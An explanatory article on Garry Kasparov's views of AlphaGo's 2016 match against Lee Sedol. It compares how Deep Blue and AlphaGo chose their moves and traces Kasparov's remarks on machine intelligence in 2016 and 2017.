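# Garry Kasparov on AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol

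## What happened in the AlphaGo match, and why was it compared with Kasparov's?

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Commentators compared the result with the chess champion Garry Kasparov's defeat by IBM's machine Deep Blue in 1997.

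Kasparov, a Russian grandmaster born in Baku in 1963, was world chess champion from 1985 to 2000. He has since written and lectured at length about competing against computers and working with them, and AlphaGo became one of his subjects.

Kasparov played two six-game matches against IBM's computer Deep Blue. In Philadelphia in February 1996, he lost the first game and was level at 2–2 after four, then won the match 4–2. IBM's engineers rebuilt the machine, and it won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½ (a draw counts as half a point). Deep Blue was the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match at normal tournament speed.

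### How Deep Blue chose a move

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's builders, describes in detail how the machine worked. Starting from the position on the board, Deep Blue generated the possible moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, building a tree of continuations. One processor searched the top of the tree and passed the positions at the ends of its branches to 29 others. Those searched a few moves further and passed their own end positions to 480 purpose-built chess chips, which searched the last levels.

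At the end of each line, a chip applied the evaluation function, the part of a game program that scores how good a position is. Deep Blue then passed the scores back up the tree, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Suppose a move by White allows three replies, leading to positions that score +2, 0 and −3 for White. Black will choose the third, so White's move is worth −3. Deep Blue scored its candidate moves this way and played the one with the highest score.

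This is brute-force search, in which a program chooses a move by examining a very large number of possible continuations. Deep Blue is usually said to have searched 200 million positions a second, a speed Campbell and colleagues report for quiet positions. In sharp tactical positions it fell to about 100 million, and the average over the longer searches of the 1997 match was 126 million. In three minutes the machine searched every line about twelve single moves deep, and it followed forcing sequences, such as a run of checks, much further.

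Deep Blue's strength depended on its evaluation function as well as its speed. The function recognised more than 8,000 features of a position, including the value and placement of the pieces, king safety and pawn structure, and each feature had an adjustable weight. After 1996 the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch designing, testing and tuning a new evaluation function, partly to fix faults that Kasparov's play had exposed. Slides on the design from the Hot Chips conference list the aim of including every evaluation term found in chess books.

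Deep Blue was in that sense a hand-crafted program, since people had written and tuned its knowledge of the game. But Plaat (2026) writes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that the team used a database of master games to set the weights, and he thinks one could therefore credit the 1997 win to machine learning as well as to brute force. That seems generous, because the games helped to settle how much each feature should count, but people had decided what the features were.

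### Why the same method failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it is placed unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but both parts of Deep Blue's method fail in Go.

Go is much harder for a computer to search than chess. Albert Silver (2016) compared the two games in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol*, a report for the chess site ChessBase. In chess, White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 positions after one round. In Go, the first player has 361 choices and the second has 360, which makes 129,960. At 200 million positions a second, a machine that tried everything would need about a minute and a half to look four stones ahead from an empty board, and more than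 eight hours to look five ahead. Good programs skip most of the bad branches, but a game of Go lasts well over 200 moves, so even a large reduction in the search helps little.

The evaluation function was arguably the worse problem. A chess program can start by counting material, with a queen worth nine pawns and a rook five, and then refine the total. Go stones are all identical, and a stone's value depends on its relation to other stones that may be half a board away. Strong players judge this largely by feel, and nobody had managed to turn that judgment into a formula.

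Go programs designed like chess programs stalled at the level of a middling amateur. The first real advance came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of moves through repeated simulation and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. Early versions played thousands of games to the end from the current position, more or less at random, and favoured the moves that won most often, so they didn't need a formula for judging positions. By 2015 this method had brought Go programs up to strong amateur standard, still well short of the best professionals.

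### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind's researchers published their method in the journal Nature in January 2016. David Silver, who led the project, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, summarized it in an accompanying article, *AlphaGo* (2016). AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks to guide it. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Training gradually adjusts the units' settings until the network's outputs fit the examples. One network reduced the number of moves to consider, and another reduced how far ahead the search had to look.

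AlphaGo's training had three stages. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe them in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, then adapt them for their own program.

1. **Copying experts.** A policy network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move. DeepMind trained one on 28.4 million positions from games on an internet Go server, each paired with the move the human expert had played. It came to predict the expert's move 57% of the time.
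2. **Self-play.** This is training in which a program plays against versions of itself and adjusts to the results. A copy of the policy network played earlier versions, and the training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less so. With no look-ahead at all, the first network won 11% of its games against Pachi, a respectable open-source Go program. After self-play the figure was 85%.
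3. **Judging positions.** The improved policy network then played itself to produce 30 million fresh positions with known results. On these DeepMind trained a value network, which takes a position and estimates who will win.

The value network served as the evaluation function, but nobody had written its criteria by hand. That makes AlphaGo a learning system, a program that gets its knowledge of the game from examples or from its own play. It still had human help, both from the expert games and from several Go concepts that Plaat lists among the networks' inputs, such as how many stones a move would capture. The ChessBase report's description of a system that learned from raw pixels fits an earlier DeepMind program for Atari video games, not AlphaGo.

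To choose a move, AlphaGo repeated the same search loop until its thinking time ran out. Starting from the current position, it followed the most promising moves through the tree it had built so far. When it reached the edge of the tree, it added new moves, each with a probability from the policy network. It scored the position there with the value network, then played the game out to the end at high speed using a much cruder method of choosing moves, and averaged the two results. It then updated the average value and visit count of every move along the path. When time ran out, it played the move it had visited most from the current position.

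Everything turns on what "most promising" means. The review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) gives the rule in simplified form. At each point the program picks the move with the largest value of

average value so far + policy probability ÷ (1 + number of visits)

The second term is a bonus. It rises with the probability that the policy network gives the move and shrinks each time the search tries it. Here are two candidate moves, with invented numbers:

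| | Average value | Policy probability | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.60 ÷ 6 = 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Move B | 0.49 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 ÷ 2 = 0.10 | 0.59 |

The program tries A. Suppose A's average value stays at 0.50. A now has six visits, so its bonus drops to 0.60 ÷ 7, or about 0.086, and its total falls to 0.586. That is just below B's 0.590, so the program tries B next. If that simulation scores 0.65, B's average rises to 0.57 and its total to about 0.64, and the search stays with B. If it scores 0.25, B's total drops to about 0.44 and the search returns to A. (The real program also multiplied the bonus by a factor that controlled how widely it explored.) A move that the policy network rates as unlikely can therefore still be chosen if it gets a few visits and they score well.

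During play, AlphaGo guided its search with the first policy network, trained only on human games, even though the self-play version was far stronger on its own. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), the likely reason is that people choose among a range of good moves, while self-play had trained the other network to concentrate on a single best one, which gives a search fewer moves to explore. Plaat still finds the choice surprising. Self-play influenced AlphaGo's moves in Seoul mainly through the value network.

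All this let AlphaGo search very selectively. By Silver and Hassabis's comparison, Deep Blue had searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo, even though chess has far fewer possibilities than Go.

### Five games in Seoul

In October 2015 AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in private in London. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap. Lee, who had won 18 international titles, was much stronger than Fan. Judging by the Fan games, he expected to win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. But AlphaGo had continued training in the five months after the Fan match.

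The match ran from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a million-dollar prize. Each side had two hours of thinking time and a short overtime. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, posted a report after every game. The first game was close and full of fighting. AlphaGo withstood Lee's hard attacks, and he resigned after 186 moves.

The most famous move of the match came in game two, on 10 March. On move 37, counting both players' moves, AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally against one of Lee's. The move helped Lee take secure territory along the side while AlphaGo gained influence over the centre, a trade that Go players are usually reluctant to make. Many who saw it on screen thought someone had put the stone in the wrong place. Lee, who had stepped out to smoke, came back, stared at the board and took nearly fifteen minutes to answer.

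Move 37 first confused and then delighted Fan Hui, whose commentary Plaat reprints. Fan later looked at the program's data and found that its expected move had been a different one until Lee's previous move, and that it rated move 37 as one a human would hardly consider. The policy network had learned from human games and gave the move little support, so under the selection rule AlphaGo must have chosen it because of the values that came back from the search. Lee resigned after 211 moves and said he had never felt ahead. The professional An Younggil did not give move 37 all the credit for the win. He admired Lee's reply and thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards.

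AlphaGo clinched the match on 12 March by winning game three. Lee started an all-or-nothing fight late in the game, but AlphaGo survived it, and Lee resigned after 176 moves.

Lee won game four the next day. AlphaGo had a good position for the first half of the game, until Lee, playing White, wedged a stone into the centre at move 78. The Chinese champion Gu Li, who had not expected the move, called it "divine". AlphaGo answered with a mistake. Its estimated chance of winning was still about 70%, and the estimate collapsed only at move 87. AlphaGo then played a string of plainly bad moves and resigned at move 180. The Go writer David Ormerod suspected a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores unlikely-looking moves so little that it can miss a crucial one. His explanation is plausible, but he was guessing without access to the program's records.

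The fifth game, on 15 March, was the longest. AlphaGo made what looked like an early error, recovered, and won when Lee resigned after 280 moves.

### Why commentators reached for 1997

People were comparing the two matches before AlphaGo's had begun. In late February, Okun (2016) reported in *Chess Players Counsel Calm As Computers Close in on Go* that Go players at an event in China had asked chess players what Kasparov's defeat had done to their game. The answers were mostly reassuring. Chess had more players than ever, though the grandmaster Alexandra Kosteniuk thought that masters commanded less respect now that anyone could get first-rate analysis from a computer. Ruslan Ponomariov, a former world champion, seemed resigned, asking "What we can do?"

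Researchers also compared the matches because Go had replaced chess as the standard test for game-playing programs after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and they had been working towards a win over a top Go professional for almost twenty years. Silver and Hassabis themselves placed AlphaGo in a series of milestones, after draughts in 1994 and Deep Blue in 1997. Both events were also short matches between a large technology company's program and a celebrated player, held in front of the world's press. Plaat judges the media attention comparable.

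In other respects the two matches were less alike. Kasparov was the reigning world champion, whereas Go had no official world ranking and Lee was widely considered one of the best four or so players alive. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue and lost the rematch by a single point. Lee had no earlier match to learn from, and his defeat was decided after three games. The machines also had little in common beyond tree search. Scientific American described the 1997 result as a triumph of "machine brawn" and attributed AlphaGo's success to its ability to improve by playing itself, a contrast Kasparov would also draw. Kasparov was 52 when Lee's match began, and he was easily the best-known champion to have lost to a machine.

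## What did Kasparov say about the match and about Lee Sedol's position?

Kasparov is known to have answered a question about the Lee match directly only once, on 31 May 2017, more than fourteen months after the last game, and he discussed AlphaGo's moves, not Lee. No comment of his from the week of the match has turned up in the press or on his website, though he may have posted one on Twitter or Facebook. From late 2016 onwards he often talked about his experience of playing Deep Blue. Much of what he said is relevant to Lee's position, though he doesn't seem to have made the comparison himself.

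### Appearances before the book

In 2016 Kasparov was working on *Deep Thinking*, his book about Deep Blue and machine intelligence, published in May 2017. AlphaGo seems to have come up rarely in his public appearances during that time. On 15 September 2016, six months after the match, he gave a keynote on artificial intelligence at a conference in Oxford. The description on his website, *Social Robotics* (2016), gives his theme as keeping human intuition, moral judgment and creativity "in the loop". It traces the history of thinking machines from the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a man hidden inside, to Deep Blue, and does not mention AlphaGo.

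Two months later Kasparov took part in a debate in Toronto on whether technology makes people more human. He described it to Holodny (2017) in the Business Insider interview *Kasparov on interplay between machine learning and humans*, published on 24 May 2017. He spoke for the motion, arguing that machines will do better at anything people know how to do, so people will have to develop what makes them unique. He recalled that the audience was about 51–49 in favour at the start and 49–51 at the end. He complained that an opponent had broken the rules by arguing over the definition of the motion, but he was amused that his side had lost to "very human arguments". His account of the debate does not mention AlphaGo. Kasparov remembered the venue as the University of Toronto, but the event was almost certainly the Lassonde Debate at York University, also in Toronto, on 16 November 2016.

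In December 2016, Kasparov appeared on the podcast of Sam Harris, an American author and neuroscientist. Friedel (2016) summarised the conversation for ChessBase in *Kasparov on the future of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of it was about American and Russian politics, and only about the last 15 minutes were about artificial intelligence. Friedel doesn't mention AlphaGo, but such a short summary could easily leave out a passing remark. Kasparov did say that he had gone back over the 1997 games with modern chess programs, and that he now had more respect for the Deep Blue team but a lower opinion of the play on both sides.

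Kasparov didn't mention AlphaGo or Go in his April 2017 TED talk, *Don't fear intelligent machines. Work with them*. This is the most surprising omission, because the talk was about living with intelligent machines and he gave it a year after the match in Seoul. He can't have overlooked AlphaGo, since Hassabis (2017), reviewing *Deep Thinking* that same month, wrote that Kasparov highlights the "radical differences" between Deep Blue and DeepMind's program. Kasparov apparently thought his own story suited a general audience better.

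The economist Tyler Cowen brought up AlphaGo in an interview with Kasparov recorded on 29 April 2017, Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017). Cowen suggested that computer chess and AlphaGo were a referendum on human intelligence, since they had shown how far people were from playing these games well. Kasparov disagreed because he thought any such game covers only a very limited area of intelligence. He soon went back to talking about Deep Blue.

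### His answer about AlphaGo's moves

A month later in New Scientist, O'Neill (2017), in *We don't need to lose out to machines, says the man who did*, asked Kasparov what he had made of the match between AlphaGo and Lee. He said that, as he understood it, AlphaGo had played some "genuinely unusual moves", strong ones "that a top human would never consider". This didn't surprise him in a game as long and subtle as Go, where a single move is worth less than in chess. He added that the machine might find entirely new ways of playing that people probably couldn't imitate.

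Kasparov was relying on other people's judgment of the moves. At about the same time, he told Demis Hassabis that he had "almost zero knowledge of the game of Go". His point was about the kind of game Go is. He didn't spell out his reasoning, but it presumably rests on a contrast with chess, where one careless move can lose a piece or the game, so players soon find out when a strange idea is bad. In a long game of Go, most moves shift the balance only a little, so it is hard to tell from the result whether an odd-looking one helped. Professionals could then overlook good moves for a very long time.

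Move 37 fits this reasoning well because it broke with professional habit, and An Younggil wouldn't give it all the credit for the win. Lee's wedge at move 78 in the fourth game fits poorly, since that move and AlphaGo's wrong reply turned the game. Kasparov himself told Hassabis that human mistakes in Go are "deadlier" than in chess. Perhaps he meant that the typical move matters less in Go and the worst mistakes matter more, but he didn't say so.

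Lee had described the moves in almost the same terms on 9 March 2016, straight after the first game and a day before move 37. "AlphaGo made some moves that no human would ever make," he said, according to *Computer draws first blood in clash with Go grandmaster* (2016). Unlike Lee, Kasparov was not shocked, but he was answering with more than a year of hindsight, so his lack of surprise in 2017 is weak evidence of what he would have predicted. The same applies to his December comment to Business Insider (2017) that he was "not surprised to see the success of AlphaGo", because a machine with fixed rules and a known goal will eventually play at a level people can't reach.

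Kasparov may well have sympathised with Lee, but he didn't say so in his New Scientist answer or in *There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine*, an article he wrote for Fortune in September 2017. The New Scientist answer contains nothing about how Lee played or how he must have felt. In the Fortune article, Kasparov discusses his own loss at length. When he turns to AlphaGo, he cites its victory that year over the world's top player, meaning the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and doesn't name Lee.

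### Playing without knowing the opponent

Kasparov gave his fullest account of the player's side in a Talks at Google conversation with Hassabis. The transcript file is dated 2019, but Hassabis mentions that his team has just come back from the match against Ke Jie, so the conversation took place soon after that match ended in late May 2017. Hassabis had been through the AlphaGo matches "from the other side" and was curious about the player's perspective. Kasparov answered with the story of Deep Blue, again without naming Lee.

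Kasparov's main grievance was about preparation. Chess players normally prepare by studying an opponent's games, and in 1996 there was almost nothing to study. Deep Blue had played a few games against other computers, but he met a different machine in Philadelphia. He expected IBM to give him more games before the rematch. The contract, which he admitted he hadn't read carefully enough, entitled him only to games from official tournaments, and Deep Blue hadn't played in any. So in 1997 he faced "another black box", which he knew was much stronger than the last. He also called his own preparation "quite lousy" and said he realized only a week before the match how hard it could be.

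Lee was in much the same position, with little to study beyond AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui five months earlier. Unlike Kasparov in 1997, he had never played an earlier version of the machine.

Kasparov and Lee reacted differently to knowing so little about the machines they faced. In the TED talk, Kasparov recalled starting the first game in 1996 unsure what the machine could do, and wondering after he lost whether it might be invincible. Lee was confident at first. He had argued that Go requires "human intuition", according to The Week's *Google AI machine beats Go master in world's hardest board game*. After the first game he said, "I didn't know that AlphaGo would play such a perfect Go," and put his chances of winning the match at 50–50.

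Kasparov also missed being able to read his opponent. By 1996 he had played 182 world championship games, and he told the TED audience that he was used to gauging his opponents' emotional state from their body language and eyes, which he couldn't do with Deep Blue. He told Cowen that human players sometimes choose a move that isn't the best because it may push a particular opponent off balance, and that this is useless against a computer.

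### Pressure and mistakes

According to Kasparov, people lose to machines largely because they can't play consistently. "We are not consistent, we cannot play under great pressure," he said on the Harris podcast in December 2016. Strong players make small inaccuracies in every game, but these often go unnoticed against another person, who makes them too. Against a machine, he told Cowen in April 2017, a player can make 45 good moves and four great ones and still throw away the win with an inaccurate fiftieth. A player who is winning tends to relax and one who is losing may get desperate, while a computer's moves aren't affected by emotion.

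He told Cowen that the resulting pressure is "simply unbearable", and that he doubted people could sustain the necessary precision in chess "or another game like Go or Shogi". This is probably the closest he came to describing Lee's position, though he was speaking about human players in general. Cowen had already mentioned AlphaGo earlier in the conversation.

Lee's account of the first game supports it. "A mistake I made at the very beginning lasted until the very last," he said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo AI has successfully beaten the Go world champion* (2016). But he also said he had a lot of fun playing, which suggests the pressure wasn't unbearable yet.

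Kasparov applied the same explanation to AlphaGo in the Business Insider interview of 24 May 2017. He said that AlphaGo looks more like what people expect of artificial intelligence than Deep Blue did, but that it still belongs to an area where machines win because humans make mistakes. A week later, in New Scientist, he spoke of strong moves that no top player would consider, which is a different explanation of why Lee lost. A calmer, better-rested Lee might have held his own if the problem was human unsteadiness, but composure would have helped him much less if AlphaGo understood parts of the game that professionals had missed. Lee's early mistake in game one fits the first explanation and move 37 fits the second, and both probably played a part.

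The fourth game fits poorly with the idea that the machine plays more steadily, since AlphaGo's play collapsed. But the game resembles a thought experiment that Kasparov put to Cowen, in which Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion, played ten games against a computer and needed to win only one to win the match. Carlsen could then look for the best moves without worrying about losing. Cowen said he would bet on the computer. Kasparov thought Carlsen had a decent chance, though below 50 per cent.

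Lee was in a similar situation in game four. He had already lost the match, so another defeat would have mattered little, and he won. Under Kasparov's rules, that win would have won him the match. But it's only one game, and Lee lost the fifth with just as little at stake.

Some of Kasparov's troubles in 1997 had more to do with IBM than with the machine. He told Hassabis that he had seen himself as part of a great scientific experiment, whereas IBM only wanted to win. He objected to the rules for restarting the computer during play, because after a restart nobody could reconstruct why it had chosen a move. After losing the second game he demanded the machine's logs, and by his account IBM refused because his anger suited the company. *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that he accused IBM's engineers of cheating after the match but later withdrew the charge.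 He told Hassabis only that IBM had bent the rules in its favour. Lee, by contrast, blamed his first defeat on his own opening.

### One loss, and what came after

Kasparov told Holodny that the first game in Philadelphia in February 1996, not the match he lost in 1997, was "the bigger milestone", because once a machine can win one game against the world champion, winning a match is only a matter of time. Computers were getting faster every year and their programs were improving, while the best human players were not improving nearly as quickly. He thought that at his best he could have held Deep Blue off for another two or three years.

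On this reasoning, the turning point for Go at the highest level was 9 March 2016, when Lee lost the first game. He lost the match three days later, whereas Kasparov lost a match to Deep Blue fifteen months after first losing a game to it. Lee's win in game four didn't change the long-run outlook, because AlphaGo could keep improving.

The two players also saw their defeats differently. Kasparov said in December 2016 that he would go down in history as the champion who "represented humanity" and lost, and in May 2017 that he felt obliged to defend humanity's honour. Lee rejected that role on the day he lost the match, saying, "Lee Sedol is the one who lost today, not humanity," according to the Lincoln Daily News. He added that AlphaGo had weaknesses, without naming them, and won the next day's game. *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?* recounts that Lee still felt he had let people down and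 apologised to the South Korean public.

Lee announced his retirement in November 2019, aged 36, telling the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even at number one he would still face "an entity that cannot be defeated". Kasparov, by contrast, went on competing for eight years after losing to Deep Blue, and in 2003 he drew two more matches against computers. He said in a TED talk that the chess world "still wanted to have a human chess champion".

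## Why did Kasparov call Deep Blue the end and AlphaGo the beginning?

Kasparov meant that Deep Blue's methods were good for playing chess and not much else, while researchers could apply AlphaGo's to many other problems. The remark appears in the New Scientist interview of 31 May 2017, where O'Neill repeated it to him without giving a source and asked what he had meant. It most likely comes from *Deep Thinking*, the new book that prompted the interview, though the wording could be O'Neill's own summary. Kasparov didn't object to it.

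Kasparov said that researchers had considered chess a perfect test bed for studying cognition, but then a machine beat the world champion "while barely scratching the surface of artificial intelligence". Deep Blue's builders learned some things about parallel processing, but he thought they already had the important science by the time of the rematch. He called AlphaGo "an entirely different thing" because its machine-learning methods "are applicable to practically anything".

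Four months later, in Fortune, Kasparov drew a similar contrast that did not involve AlphaGo. He wrote that after losing in 1997 he realized that the era of human versus intelligent machine was ending in chess but "only getting started in every other aspect of our lives". In this version, Deep Blue marks both the end and the beginning, and the contrast concerns competition between people and machines rather than research methods, as it did in New Scientist. The New Scientist claim is riskier because it holds only if AlphaGo's methods work elsewhere.

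### Why chess was a poor test of intelligence

Kasparov told Holodny that Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener, three of the founders of computer science, all saw chess as the ultimate test. They expected a machine that could beat strong players to mark the dawn of artificial intelligence. On Conversations with Tyler, he called this a natural choice, because people had for centuries seen chess skill as a mark of unique intelligence, and the founders knew little about Go or shogi (Japanese chess). But he thought they were wrong. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov (2010) had already called the link between chess and general intelligence an incorrect assumption, "as pleasant as it might be".

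Chess failed as a test because a machine could play it well without thinking like a human. Kasparov told Cowen that brute force could crunch chess once the hardware was fast enough, the databases big enough and the algorithms smart enough. In an April 2017 Wall Street Journal essay, he wrote that Deep Blue didn't think like him, just as a calculator doesn't need pencil and paper for long division. A grandmaster uses experience to pick out what matters in a position, while the machine "grinds through every possible move for both sides".

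His best-known version of this point compares Deep Blue to an alarm clock. In the 2010 essay, he wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, and that losing to a $10 million alarm clock hadn't made him feel any better. He repeated the comparison in 2017, to Holodny and in his talk with Hassabis.

Kasparov's comparison depends on a distinction he explained to Holodny between intelligence as a result and intelligence as a process. Deep Blue was intelligent by its result, because it played grandmaster-level chess, but not by its process, because its high-speed search revealed nothing about how people think. Kasparov estimated, very roughly, that his own choice of a move was 1% calculation and 99% understanding, and that for a machine the proportions were reversed.

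Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, described the machine less dismissively in *Deep Blue developer speaks on how to beat Go and crack chess*, an interview The Verge published during the Seoul match in March 2016. He said the team had realized that brute force alone wouldn't beat the world champion. People are very good at following the critical lines of play a long way, and Deep Blue had to do that too. Kasparov's comparison of Deep Blue to an alarm clock is therefore unfair to the engineering. But Campbell also said the team only wanted the machine to play well, not to copy human style, so he and Kasparov agree that Deep Blue didn't model how a human plays.

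In the same interview with Holodny, Kasparov advised people to accept that machines decide differently and to look at the results. This is compatible with his alarm-clock remark, because a machine can be useful without teaching anyone about the mind. Kasparov also told O'Neill that AlphaGo's strategies depended on the machine's "unique capabilities". AlphaGo can still be the beginning without thinking like a person, as long as its method works on other problems.

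### An old idea that came back

Learning was already an old idea in 2016, and Kasparov saw AlphaGo as a return to an early ambition. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017), a review of the book, describes the choice chess programmers faced from the start between two kinds of search, which Shannon had set out in 1949. A Type A program looks at every possible move, going one step deeper with each pass. A Type B program follows only a few promising moves a long way, which is closer to what people do. Deep Blue was mainly Type A, though it skipped lines it could prove were no better than one it had already found.

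Kasparov told Hassabis in their Talks at Google conversation that the pioneers had expected good chess programs to come from understanding, not brute force. Turing had written a program by 1952, before he had a computer to run it on, and worked out its moves on paper. But brute force "kept coming", and the alternatives couldn't compete. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and one of Kasparov's teachers, worked on one of them, which Kasparov described as a "parallel concept of learning" and said had failed. By the early 1970s, he said, brute force had won. With AlphaGo, he said, the field seemed to be returning to the pioneers' idea, and "maybe it will prove to be superior".

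This account conflates understanding with learning. In much of the early work Kasparov describes, programmers tried to write a master's way of thinking into a program by hand, which doesn't require the program to learn anything. Campbell gives a similar history but mentions only programs that tried to play "in a more human style" and lost easily to ones that searched widely with a fairly shallow evaluation. AlphaGo revived the hope for a more selective search and is much closer to Type B than Deep Blue was, but its selectivity came from training.

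Hassabis, reviewing *Deep Thinking* for Nature in April 2017, dates the retreat from learning to the 1980s and 1990s, later than Kasparov does. He writes that laboratories wanted quick results and gave up general, learning-based approaches for narrow, hand-coded programs that exploited the speed of computers. He was probably thinking of artificial intelligence research as a whole, while Kasparov was talking about chess, where brute force became the dominant approach early.

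Kasparov had wanted a change of direction in computer chess long before AlphaGo. In the 2010 essay he complained that every new chess program used the same basic ideas from the 1960s and 1970s, because brute force played the best chess and nobody would pay for anything else. Now that the contest against machines was over, he suggested going back to the original goal of a program that thinks like a human, "perhaps even by learning the game as a human does". He didn't mention Go or predict that anyone would build such a program. But the essay is good evidence that his praise for AlphaGo in 2017 was more than politeness towards Hassabis, who had just reviewed his book favourably.

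### How general was AlphaGo?

In his review, Hassabis makes the strongest case that the two machines differ in kind. He writes that Deep Blue couldn't have played even noughts and crosses without complete reprogramming. It lacked generality, adaptability and learning, and he says Kasparov had reached a similar conclusion. AlphaGo's learning algorithm, by contrast, held promise "far beyond the game for which it was created". Hassabis reports that Kasparov relished this prospect and discussed uses from machine translation to medical diagnosis.

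The noughts-and-crosses test favours AlphaGo less than Hassabis suggests. The program that beat Lee couldn't have played noughts and crosses either, since its networks had trained only on Go. But it would have been easier to adapt to another game. Deep Blue's team would have had to write new knowledge by hand, whereas DeepMind could reuse most of its training method and let the program acquire the knowledge. That is a large advantage, but in early 2017 it was still mostly unproven. In January 2016 Silver and Hassabis had expressed only a "hope" that their general-purpose methods could one day help with problems such as climate modelling and disease analysis. Kasparov presented that hope as a fact when he said "practically anything".

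Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who built the champion draughts program Chinook, held a more guarded version of the same view. In *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (2017), his review of the book, he writes that Deep Blue had no general problem-solving ability and "little long-term impact on the field of AI", but that AlphaGo's technology "may have the potential" to be used more widely. His agreement is stronger evidence than Hassabis's because he had no stake in DeepMind and included draughts programs among the "idiots savants" that years of such work had produced.

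Campbell was less sure that AlphaGo's approach would travel even as far as chess. He was impressed by the learned evaluation, since a fairly good chess player like himself could write a decent evaluation function for chess in a few hours, but Go was much harder. He would be more impressed if DeepMind showed that the method worked for many other games. In chess he thought it might beat every grandmaster but not the best existing programs, because search matters more there. (DeepMind put this to the test in 2017 with a successor called AlphaZero.)

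He also expected an AlphaGo victory to be a kind of ending. Research on games like chess and Go would "start to wind down", he said, because players of these games can see everything they need to know and nothing happens by chance, which is rarely true of real problems. Research would shift to practical uses such as healthcare. This is compatible with Kasparov's remark, since AlphaGo could end board games as a research challenge and still be a beginning for other fields.

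### "Still brute force"

Kasparov qualified the contrast between the machines. In December 2017 he told Business Insider that the Go program was a different kind of machine, which didn't rely heavily or exclusively on brute force. He added, "It's still brute force but you have elements of deep learning."

The numbers only partly support him. AlphaGo searched about 60,000 positions a second, less than a three-thousandth of Deep Blue's top speed, but that is still 3.6 million a minute, far more than any person could consider. More hardware also made it stronger. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the Nature paper on AlphaGo, reports that a version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips won 77% of its games against a version running on 48 processors and 8 graphics chips.

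But AlphaGo relied on learning much more than "elements" suggests. Its self-trained policy network, without any search, usually beat Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move. Silver and colleagues found that a single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with that policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo did need search to reach professional strength, since the policy network alone played only as well as a good amateur, but it would be more accurate to call it a learning system with a good deal of search.

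### Games and everything else

His other, more serious reservation was that even with AlphaGo "we're still staying in the territory of games". He said this in the Holodny interview of 24 May 2017, where he also attributed the machines' success to human mistakes. But a week later New Scientist printed his claim that AlphaGo's methods apply to practically anything.

The two statements can both be true if the first is about what AlphaGo had done and the second is about what its methods might do. In December he explained the difficulty more clearly, telling Business Insider that machines will always dominate closed systems such as Go, but that nobody should assume the knowledge transfers automatically to an "open-ended system". This substantially weakens his claim about "practically anything". Most decisions outside games lack the known rules and clear results that are available in Go.

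Kasparov's favourite example of a practical use partly avoids this problem. He told O'Neill that the biggest public impact might come in medical diagnosis, where a machine doesn't need to be nearly perfect. Nobody would trust a self-driving car that was only 99% accurate, but doctors diagnose many conditions correctly just 60% or 70% of the time, so a machine that reached 90%, alone or working with a doctor, would be a huge improvement. His figures are loose, and he gave no source. The argument also has little to do with AlphaGo's self-play, since a program can't learn medicine by playing against itself. It supports machine learning in general, which is probably what he had in mind.

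### What people know how they do

Kasparov had a rule for where machines would overtake people. In April 2017 he told Cowen that machines will eventually do better at "everything that we know how to do". A month later he gave Holodny a narrower version, in which machines will do better at "anything that we know how we do", and said that knowing how was the key element. The narrower version excludes skills like cycling, because most people know how to ride a bicycle but few can explain how they keep their balance. He told Hassabis that the rule works because people can communicate what they understand and so, one way or another, turn it into code. He told Holodny that machines are vulnerable where people can't explain what they do.

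Hassabis had answered this in their conversation just before Kasparov stated the rule. They were discussing Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy. Hassabis said that to build a system by hand, programmers have to understand a skill well enough to write it down, and nobody understands vision or cycling that well. A learning system such as AlphaGo might avoid this problem by picking up the skill from experience, as people do.

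Hassabis's argument is consistent with the rule but removes the reassurance Kasparov took from it. Machines may well win wherever people can explain their methods, but that doesn't mean people will win where they can't. Go is the obvious example, since AlphaGo learned to judge positions without anyone putting the professionals' feel for them into words.

Deep Blue had arguably broken the limit already in chess. When a member of the AlphaGo team asked how people manage with so little calculation, Kasparov said that a player looks at one or two options, and that he didn't know how he knew they were the best. He couldn't explain how he chose his moves, but Deep Blue could still beat him because it calculated instead of imitating him.

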